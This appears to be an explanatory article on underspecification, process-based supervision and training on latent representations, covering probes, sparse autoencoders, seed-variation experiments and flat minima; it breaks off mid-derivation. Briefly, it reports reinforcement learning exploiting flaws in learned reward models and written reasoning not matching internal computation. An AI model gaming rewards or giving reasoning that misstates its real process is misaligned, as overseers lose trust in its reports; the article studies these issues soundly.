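# Supervising a Model's Internal Process: Underspecification, Process-Based Supervision and Training on Latent Representations

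## Training signals and what happens inside a model

Supervising a model's internal process means training a neural network on how it reaches an answer as well as on the answer itself. Most training only compares the network's output with the output its developers wanted and adjusts the network until the two match, regardless of how the network computed its output. Process supervision adds feedback on the reasoning steps a language model writes on its way to an answer. Latent-representation supervision uses information about the numbers a network computes internally, or control over those numbers, to help determine how training changes the network.

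A school word problem shows why someone might want to supervise more than a model's answers. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021) includes this example: John delivered 3 letters at every house, and he delivered to 8 houses. How many letters did he deliver? A sound method works out what the question asks for and combines the relevant quantities, giving 3 × 8 = 24. Multiplying the two numbers just because the word "every" tends to go with multiplication also gives 24, so checking only the answer can't distinguish the two methods.

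### How training changes a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The function works in layers, each of which takes the numbers from the previous layer, combines them using its own weights, and passes the result on. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

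Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the correct token is "24", a model that gives it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, backpropagation works backwards from the loss through the layers to compute how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

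Developers usually train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose, such as worked solutions to word problems. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can vary this sequence. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes.

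Nobody writes the method for solving word problems at any of these stages. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Training on answers also changes the computation behind them, because backpropagation reaches every layer. But the loss depends only on the answer. If the sound method and the cue both give "24" a probability of 0.99, both have a loss of about 0.01, so the loss does not favour either one.

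### Performance on familiar and unfamiliar problems

Training error is the error on the examples used in training. Held-out error is the error on examples kept back from training, so it would be high for a model that had merely memorised its training problems. Held-out examples are usually in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same source as the training data. Low training error and low held-out error do not guarantee good out-of-distribution behaviour, which is what the model does on inputs from a different source.

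A held-out test can't detect that a model relies on a surface cue when the cue also works on the held-out problems. *Mapping to Declarative Knowledge for Word Problem Solving* (2017) reports that in one collection of arithmetic problems, the verb "give" appeared only with subtraction in both the training and the test problems, so a system that had learned this association got every "give" question right.

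Patel and colleagues measured how often a solver could give the expected answer without seeing the question. The best solver at the time scored 88.7% and 82.2% on held-out problems from two standard collections. They then deleted the question from each test problem, leaving only the story before it, and did not change the training. The solver still scored 77.7% and 64.4%.

They also built a solver that had no information about word order. It scored 77.9% on one collection and 51.2% on the other. On the problem about John's letters, it put all its weight on the word "every" and correctly multiplied. They then changed the problem to ask how many houses John visited if he delivered 3 letters at every house and 24 letters in all. The solver again put its weight on "every" and computed 3 × 24 = 72, but the correct answer is 8. Even the best ordinary solver got fewer than half right on a new set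 of simple variations like this one.

Patel and colleagues claimed only that a solver as brittle as the crippled one could score well, not that every solver relies on single words as it did. The solvers were also small, and *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (2023) notes that more training problems later improved results on the variations. Today's language models can do arithmetic of this kind easily. The point about testing still holds, though. The held-out problems shared the cue, so the held-out score could not distinguish a solver that used it from one that did not. Underspecification means that a training procedure could return many models that do equally well on such a test.

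### Latent representations and the residual stream

If we cannot tell from a network's answers which method it uses, we can examine its computation. After training, a network's weights stay fixed, but it computes new numbers, called activations, for each input. The activations at an intermediate layer form a vector (an ordered list of numbers), which is the latent representation of that input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which the latent representations have a convenient structure. Each token position starts with a vector that stands for the token. Every layer takes the current vectors as input, computes something from them, and adds its result back. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule for a layer is

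new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output,

where attention is the part of the layer that moves information between token positions and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the part that transforms the information at a single position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers pass information to one another through it. It may have a few hundred dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

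By the end of the problem about John, the residual stream might hold the two numbers, the presence of the word "every" and the fact that the question asks for a total, added together in one vector. Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction or pattern in this space that corresponds to a concept. That concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues report that its strong form, that every concept has a direction, is false for some models. The weaker claim, that many concepts have one, has better support, and most of the tools for reading and changing latent representations rely on it.

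### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. To build one for "the question asks for a total", a researcher collects problems that do and do not ask for a total, runs the model on each with its weights frozen (held fixed), and records the latent representation h at some layer. The researcher then fits a vector w and a number b so that

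score = w·h + b

comes out high for problems of the first sort and low for the rest. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose h has only two dimensions and training the probe gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For a problem with h = (2, 1), the score is 2×2 − 1×1 − 1 = 2. For a problem with h = (0, 1), it is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. The standard logistic function turns these scores into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the probe classifies the first problem as asking for a total and the second as asking for something else.

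A probe with many parameters can memorise the answers to its training examples instead of reading them from the model. One check is to retrain it with random labels, which it can fit only by memorising. Linear probes like the one above tend to do much worse on random labels than on real ones, which suggests they aren't just memorising, while more complicated probes often do well on both, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*.

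Probes need someone to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ by adding up dictionary directions in the amounts that z gives. In the standard version, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training minimises

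‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Someone has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. One feature might respond to the word "every" and another to questions about totals.

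A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pre-training compute. The autoencoder's features may also not include a concept that matters.

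Unlike a probe, a steering vector changes the model's activations. A common way to compute one is to average the activations over inputs that show some trait, then subtract the average over inputs that do not. Adding the resulting vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations while the model runs pushes its behaviour towards the trait. If the two averages in the toy example were (2, 1) and (0, 1), then v would be (2, 0), and adding it to the second problem's vector with α = 1 would move the probe's score from −2 to 2, though the model's answer might not change.

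### Information present and information used

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A network might well represent that a question asks for a number of houses, then multiply anyway because later layers respond to the word "every". A probe for what the question asks would be right every time, even though the model would still give the wrong answer, 72.

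Belinkov describes an experiment that supports this worry. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still detect the property from the models' activations.

Finding out whether a model uses some information takes an intervention: change the representation and see what happens to the output. One way is to erase what the probe reads, by subtracting from h the part of it that lies along w:

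h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

In the toy example, this turns (2, 1) into (0.8, 1.6) and (0, 1) into (0.4, 0.8). Both now get a score of −1, so the probe can no longer tell the two problems apart. If the model's answers get worse after the erasure, that is evidence that the model was using the erased information. Another test is to copy the relevant part of the activations from one problem into another and see whether the second problem's answer changes to match. Steering can be used as a test on the same principle.

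Experiments have given mixed results on whether models use the information that probes can read. Giulianelli and colleagues, in work that Belinkov reviews, used a probe for whether a subject is singular or plural to adjust a language model's activations, and the model became better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical properties that probes could read accurately and found that the model's predictions did not always get much worse. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the information, and each case needs its own test.

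The tests have weaknesses too. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after an erasure does not prove that the model wasn't using the information, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere. A changed output does not establish the mechanism either, because the erasure may have damaged other concepts, and steering may work through a route the model does not normally take.

### Where a training signal can attach

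A language model's training signal comes from a judgement of its final output, its written steps or its latent representations. The three cases differ in what is judged, but in each one backpropagation carries the resulting correction through the network.

A signal on the final output is the simplest to provide. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for format, which included putting the reasoning between designated tags. Neither reward scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for either outcomes or steps because it had seen large-scale reinforcement learning exploit the flaws in such models. When rewards cover only the final answer and format, a solver that works out what the question means earns the same for writing 24 as one that reacts to the word "every".

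If a model writes out its working, the training signal can be applied to the written steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the errors this can catch. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained on final answers correctly answered 12, but it wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day. A check of the steps would reject this solution even though its final answer is right.

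However, written steps are still part of the model's output. A model could correctly write "3 letters for each of 8 houses, so 3 × 8 = 24" when it actually multiplied because the problem contained the word "every". Uesato and colleagues caution that the written reasoning does not necessarily represent the internal reasoning, most of which happens in the activations.

Attaching the signal to the latent representations is an attempt to target that part directly. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a frozen language model to assess whether a factual claim was sound and whether a correction dealt with the error, then used the correction scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. For John's letters, the signal might come from a probe that detects whether the model represents what the question asks for. But training could strengthen the probe's reading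 while "every" still determined the answer, so the model would represent what the question asks for without using it. A probe can also be wrong about the concept it is supposed to read.

Signals on the written steps and on the latent representations therefore require more resources than checking the answer, and either can train something other than what was intended. The question is when either adds something that a signal on the final output cannot.

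## Why equal training error does not settle how a model will behave

Models that earn the same best score in training often behave differently on new inputs, so a signal on the final output is not always enough to determine how a model will behave. Until the questions change, a solver that reacts to the word "every" can score as well as one that reasons soundly.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define underspecification for a whole pipeline, meaning the network design, the training data, the training method and the check on held-out data. The pipeline picks a predictor f from a set F of possible ones by looking for low risk. Risk is the average loss on the training distribution P, the source of both the training and the held-out examples:

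R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is an input from P, Y is its correct answer and ℓ is the loss. F* is the set of near-optimal predictors in F that the pipeline could return and whose risks are about equal. A pipeline is underspecified if F* has many members.

A large F* can be harmless, since two networks can have different weights and still give the same answer to every input. It becomes a problem when members of F* give different answers to out-of-distribution inputs. The pipeline selects only on risk under P, so it may return a different predictor from the one the developers want, even if F* contains that one.

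### Cues that the best predictor has to use

A model can also behave badly because using a bad cue improves its predictions on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their example is a network that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs and relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographed skin does not show, and the ink would then carry some of that information. In that case, the best predictor for those photographs has to use the ink, and it will do badly in a clinic that photographs lesions before doctors mark them. A network that ignored the ink would have a higher held-out error, so it would not belong to F*.

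The word problems are different because the sound method gives the right answer on every problem where the cue does. The predictor the developers want is in F*, but the data do not distinguish it from the other predictors there.

Training several networks in the same way helps to distinguish structural failure from underspecification. If every good predictor must use a bad cue in the data, all the networks should show the same defect. If they have equal held-out scores but fail in different ways, those particular failures were not necessary for good prediction.

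Another difference is that making a network ignore the ink lowers its held-out score, whereas under underspecification a developer can rule out a bad cue without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found a preliminary example in a network that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. Its predictions depended partly on the time of day when staff ordered tests, but a version trained without the time stamps did just as well on ordinary held-out records.

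### An epidemic with two possible futures

The clearest example in D'Amour and colleagues has only two adjustable numbers. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R), and describes how the three groups change over time:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D.

Here β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The task is to estimate β and D from early infection counts and then forecast the rest of the epidemic.

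Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I.

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and we can learn only that rate from the early counts. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 gives a rate of 1.3 − 1 = 0.3, and β = 0.35 with D = 20 gives 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.3. Infections double about every 2.3 days with either pair. In a city of a million people with ten infected at the start, both pairs give a prediction of roughly 660 infected after two weeks.

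The forecasts separate once a noticeable share of the city has caught the disease. What matters then is βD, the number of people one infected person would infect if everyone else were susceptible. It is 1.3 for the first pair and 7 for the second. Infections peak when dI/dt = 0, which happens when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). To find the height of the peak, divide the second equation by the first:

dI/dS = −1 + N/(βD·S).

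Integrating from the start of the epidemic, when S/N ≈ 1 and I/N ≈ 0, gives

I/N = 1 − S/N + ln(S/N)/(βD),

and setting S/N = 1/(βD) gives

peak infected share = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD).

For βD = 1.3, the peak share of people infected at once is 1 − 1.262/1.3, or about 3%. For βD = 7, it is 1 − 2.946/7, or about 58%. So two models whose predictions agree for the first two weeks predict peaks of about 29,000 and 579,000 people infected at once.

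D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the SIR model itself, so any errors in the forecasts could not come from the model being unrealistic. They fitted β and D by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Some of the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists address this by using outside information, such as studies of how the virus behaves in patients, to help estimate D. If patients were found to stay infectious for about 20 days, that would rule out the first pair. Early counts from a second city with the same disease would not help, because they would give 0.3 again.

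### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A held-out test estimates R_P(f), and a larger test makes the estimate more precise. But the members of F* have nearly the same R_P(f), so a larger test only confirms that their values are close.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a case in which two rules fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs. They trained small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. One possible rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. A stricter rule also requires correct nesting, so that no bracket closes before one has opened. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". They agree on all of the million training strings and thousand validation strings. More strings of this kind would not help to choose between the rules, but ")(" would,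 because only the counting rule accepts it.

All 270 transformers reached at least 99% validation accuracy. On a thousand strings where the rules disagree, some models applied the counting rule and others applied the nesting rule. A few single-layer models instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They could not have used this rule on the familiar strings, because they would have accepted half of the strings they should reject. The models differed in depth and training settings as well as in random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule, but among those with two or three layers, the seed could affect which rule a model learned.

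Ordinary data usually contain some examples on which two competing rules give different answers. If the rules differ on one example in 10,000, a training set of ten million contains about a thousand examples that fit only the correct rule, while a test set of 10,000 contains about one. More data from the same source can therefore help, but only if the source occasionally produces such examples.

### The experiments of 2020

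D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training the same model repeatedly while changing something that should not matter, usually the random seed. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, then gave them stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe behaviour that ordinary held-out data do not. A stress test may score subgroups of the data separately, use data from a different source, or alter one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

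One experiment used a linear model instead of a neural network. The model, called a polygenic risk score, predicts a trait from many genetic variants. These variants come in clusters so closely correlated that one member can represent the rest, so modellers usually keep one per cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept, using data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank. All 1,000 did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on a group the study labelled "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings. A standard procedure for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice on the British data and no better on the other group.

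They also derived a theoretical result for networks of the form

f_W(x) = θᵀσ(Wx),

where W holds random weights that stay fixed, σ is a simple nonlinear function and training adjusts only θ. As the number of neurons, the number of examples and the size of the input grow in fixed proportion, two networks with different random W end up with the same in-distribution error. Yet it is possible to find a small shift, added to every input, that roughly triples the risk of one network and barely affects its twin. The shift has to be designed against a particular W, so this proves that such differences exist without showing how often they turn up.

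For their image experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ImageNet, the usual benchmark, was 75.9% ± 0.11. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network with more pre-training. The stress tests, which were not designed against any particular network, used corrupted ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a separate collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

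| Test | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT, mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy among the ResNet-50 copies was about twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only twice as large on ObjectNet. Average accuracy fell by far more than the spread in every case, so most of the loss was common to all the copies, and picking the best seed would have recovered little of it. Copies with similar accuracies can still disagree on many images. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

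For text, the team pre-trained BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters, five times and fine-tuned each resulting model 20 times. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, every model's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The team then measured how closely each model's gender associations for professions matched US employment figures. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and had little relation to the model's accuracy. A model could do the task well without relying on the stereotype, and how much it relied on it depended largely on chance in training.

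### Language models since 2025

ResNet-50 and BERT are old models, and better ones might not have the same problem. In 2025 and 2026, several groups repeated the experiments with newer designs.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to turn English statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each setting. For "the dog that can bark has eaten", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and gives "has the dog that can bark eaten?". A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "can the dog that bark has eaten?". Every question example in training fitted both rules. On sentences where the rules give different answers, most of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, so an average over the seeds would describe almost none of them. Li and colleagues found the same split among 79 transformers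 on this task, all with perfect in-distribution accuracy.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a released model that transcribes speech by joining a speech encoder to a language model, six times on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings. The runs started from identical weights and differed only in their random seed, which affected the order of the examples and some random noise in training. On held-out audiobook recordings, the word error rates of the six runs differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different set of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the audiobooks did worst. A version of the model with four times as many parameters showed the same pattern across three seeds, with gaps of 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

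The seed also changed how errors were distributed across groups of speakers. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate in another test collection, the error rate varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. The usual confidence interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for randomness in training.

Other work has found much more agreement. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models using three seeds and 96 training configurations, then tested them on 34 grammatical phenomena. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and 90% of the gaps were no larger than 0.160. The larger gaps tended to occur on phenomena the models had not learned well. Three seeds can easily miss a minority outcome, though. If one run in ten learns a different rule, three runs will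 miss it 73% of the time.

Larger models seem to vary less between random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in seed. Late in training, the larger models became more similar again, but the smaller ones did not. Models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, so models that agreed well on average could still disagree on unusual text.

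Few groups can afford to pre-train a large model many times. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten runs at each of five sizes, but the largest had only 410 million parameters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied ten runs at each of the same sizes and found that some abilities appear abruptly, at a point in training that depends on chance. How far this applies to the largest current models is unknown. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the effect of random starting weights on generalisation as an open question.

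### When the spread is too small to matter

Some of the variation between seeds is only noise from the choice of test examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck with those particular images.

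To estimate how much the classifiers truly differed, Jordan subtracted the variation that would arise if each network's errors on different images were independent:

true variance = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ Var(error on image i)],

where n is the number of test images. The observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would have produced 0.145. Since √(0.149² − 0.145²) is about 0.03, the networks were almost equally good on the underlying distribution. Anyone who only needs accuracy on images from that distribution can train once and stop.

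The same calculation gives a different result when the inputs change. For a thousand networks trained on ImageNet, the true standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, one of the shifted collections. With the larger deviation, about one pair in every 50 runs would differ by more than a point on the sketches. That difference is still small and wouldn't matter for many purposes, but Ginjala and colleagues' 8.57 points would.

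Whether a spread matters also depends on the comparison you want to make. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that had been comparing training recipes by running each one once. With 1,000 test questions, they expected a margin of error of about 3.4 points. When they changed only the seed, the variation from training was roughly twice as large, so they had been reporting differences too small for their method to detect.

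### What wider data and stress tests can do

More varied training data reduced the effect of the seed in Ginjala and colleagues' experiment. They compared the seed's effect with the effect of compressing the audio more or less heavily before it reached the language model. With 460 hours of training data, the seed mattered more than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours, including more difficult recordings, the seed mattered more in 6 of 30. Quantity alone does not explain the improvement, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings had made the seed's effect 1.37 times larger. Their attempt to separate the effects of variety and quantity was too small to be conclusive.

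Zhao and colleagues' language experiments suggest why the kind of data matters. The researchers added sentences whose structure hinted at the correct grammatical rule. With more of these sentences, models were more likely to learn that rule. But models trained with some random seeds still learned the crude rule, even when all the added sentences favored the correct one, because no question in the training data contradicted the crude rule.

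The result was different when the training data directly included the tested skill. Zhao and colleagues partly reset a language model with half a billion parameters 80 times and trained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others failed almost completely. Above 20%, all 80 copies learned it. A model three times the size learned it every time at 10%. A larger model or more relevant data can therefore remove this split between copies, though here the difficulty was learning a format, and no other rule fitted the training data equally well.

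Stress tests can reveal a difference between models, but they don't remove it unless developers use the results to choose a model or change the training. They also cover only the behaviours somebody thought to test. Across the BERT models, D'Amour and colleagues found that a good score on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of the score on another. Once developers have used a stress test to choose a model, that model's score on the test is no longer an independent check.

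Retraining with new seeds can fail to reveal underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) demonstrated this with images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, any one tile was enough to predict the label. Ordinary training always produced networks that used the handwritten digit, the easiest of the four. These networks scored 99.8% when the digit determined the label and about 50%, no better than guessing, when the house number or the vehicle did. Someone who retrained such a network many times would see little variation and might wrongly conclude that the data allowed only this solution.

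Teney and colleagues' remedy is to train several networks at once and penalise them for relying on the same things. The input gradient ∇f of a network measures how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For each pair of networks, they add to the loss the term

cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂) = (∇f₁·∇f₂)² / (‖∇f₁‖² ‖∇f₂‖²).

The term is zero if one network responds only to the digit and the other only to the vehicle, because their gradients have no pixels in common, and it is 1 if both respond to the same pixels in the same proportions. A second term keeps the gradients close to the ways real images vary, which discourages the networks from meeting this requirement with meaningless single pixels. With eight networks, further fine-tuning and some recombination, the best network for each tile averaged 85.4% across the four tests, compared with 85.5% for networks trained directly on the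 test conditions.

The method produces many networks, and someone still has to choose the right one. Teney and colleagues also tested the method on recognising tumours in tissue images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Ordinary training of the final classifier gave 68.4% accuracy at these new hospitals, with almost no variation between seeds. The best of the deliberately varied classifiers, after fine-tuning and recombination, reached 82.5%, but accuracy on the original hospitals did not indicate which classifier this was. The 82.5% result assumes a perfect choice, though fewer than a thousand labelled images from the new hospitals would have been enough to make a nearly perfect one.

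When no such sample exists, a model's internals may offer another way to choose. Li and colleagues looked at how their transformers processed the familiar bracket strings, on which every model gave the right answers. Some models had attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention) that detected where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. These models usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. But when Li and colleagues disabled the heads, they found that some had been working against the rule. The presence of the heads helped to predict a model's behaviour even where the heads did not produce it.

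## What decides which of the equal solutions is learned

When many solutions fit the training data equally well, training often returns the same one every time, as with the handwritten digit in Teney and colleagues' experiment. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training procedure favour some of these solutions over others.

Architecture affects which solution a model learns. Among Li and colleagues' transformers, only deeper ones ever learned the nesting rule for brackets. The optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the order of the data, the initial weights and the length of training also have an effect. In its research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds the way text is split into tokens and regularisation, which means extra penalties, such as weight decay, that discourage some solutions. AISI argues that the biases these factors create, rather than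 the training loss, govern what a model does on new kinds of input.

### Language models with the same loss

Testing whether something other than the loss matters requires models whose losses really are equal. That is difficult with ordinary text, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on it. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) instead generated artificial text from random processes they had written, including a grammar with random rules. They trained models to fill in a hidden token. Because they knew the grammar, they could compute the true probability of every possible token and the lowest achievable loss, 3.196. Any two models that reach this loss must give the same probabilities on this kind of text.

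They then trained a linear probe on each model's latent representations to recover something the text did not state, such as which grammatical category had produced a certain part of the sentence. They compared models in three ways.

The simplest comparison was between earlier and later versions of the same model. After the loss had stopped improving, further training raised the probe's accuracy by 1.6 points on text from the grammar and by 4.0 points on text from a simpler process.

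They also compared models of different sizes. At almost the same loss, larger models were 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points more accurate on three kinds of text. A small network can be copied into a larger one by setting the extra weights to zero, so the larger network could also represent the smaller one's worse solution, but training did not produce it.

Finally, Liu and colleagues changed the training method by giving one transformer an additional objective meant to make its representations less useful without raising its loss. They also evaluated an imaginary "lookup table" model that represents a sentence only as the list of correct probabilities.

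| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to spoil the representations | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss but the worst accuracy. Ordinary training must therefore have made something useful more accessible in the representations than it is in the output probabilities.

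A probe's accuracy does not show how the model itself behaves on unfamiliar inputs, and Liu and colleagues used artificial text. They acknowledge that on real text, where models are usually still some way from the lowest possible loss, a lower loss generally accompanies better performance.

### Why training noise favours flat solutions

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that training drifts towards flat minima, which are settings of the weights where the loss stays low if the weights move a little. Take a model with two weights, a and b, and the loss

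L = (ab − 1)².

Any pair with ab = 1 has zero loss, including (1, 1) and (4, 0.25). Adding 0.1 to b raises the loss to 0.01 at the first pair and to 0.16 at the second, so the first is flatter. The usual measure is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Here it is 2(a² + b²), or 4 for the first pair and about 32 for the second.

A language model's weights keep moving even at the lowest possible loss, because text is never fully predictable. If either "cat" or "dog" could fill a gap, each example moves the weights slightly towards whichever word it contains. These movements average out to zero, so the weights jitter around the minimum. Liu and colleagues proved that when many minima connect to one another, the jitter also produces a slow drift along them:

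dθ/dt = −¼ ∇_Γ Tr(H),

where θ stands for the weights, H is the Hessian and ∇_Γ is the gradient taken only along the set of minima. The weights move in the direction that makes the trace smaller, which means towards flatter solutions with the same loss.

The measurements fit this account. On a third task, the ordinary transformer had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the deliberately spoiled one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Among models of different sizes, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

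Liu and colleagues proved for one small case that flatness leads to useful representations. A one-layer transformer has to restore a missing bracket in a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It can do so with two neurons that count the brackets, or with many random features whose contributions partly cancel. Both solutions have zero loss, but the counting solution is the flattest. With high probability, a new output layer trained on top of it will also count correctly in strings where the numbers are unequal.

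The general proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate close to zero, starting from a minimum. The experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate optimiser, so the proof does not strictly apply to them. Flatness also can't determine behaviour by itself. In the example with a and b, both pairs give the same product, so a model that uses only the product would behave the same on every input with either pair.

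### When a simpler solution beats a more accurate one

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea to argue that training may return a solution that fits the data slightly worse than another. The argument comes from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. Most of the theory's results concern Bayesian learning, which gives every region of possible weights a probability instead of choosing one set of weights. A region's probability depends on how well its weights fit the n training examples and on how much of the region fits them well.

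The free energy F of a region is the negative logarithm of its probability, leaving out a constant that is the same for all regions. For large n,

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss per example at the region's best point and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. A region with lower free energy is more probable. In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the number of weights. It is smaller when weights can change together without affecting the loss. The example above has two weights, but the loss depends only on their product, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. It is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (4, 0.25), although their traces differ, so λ and the trace measure different things.

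Now compare a simple solution with a more complex one that has a slightly lower loss. The simple one is more probable if

loss gap < (λ gap) × log n / n.

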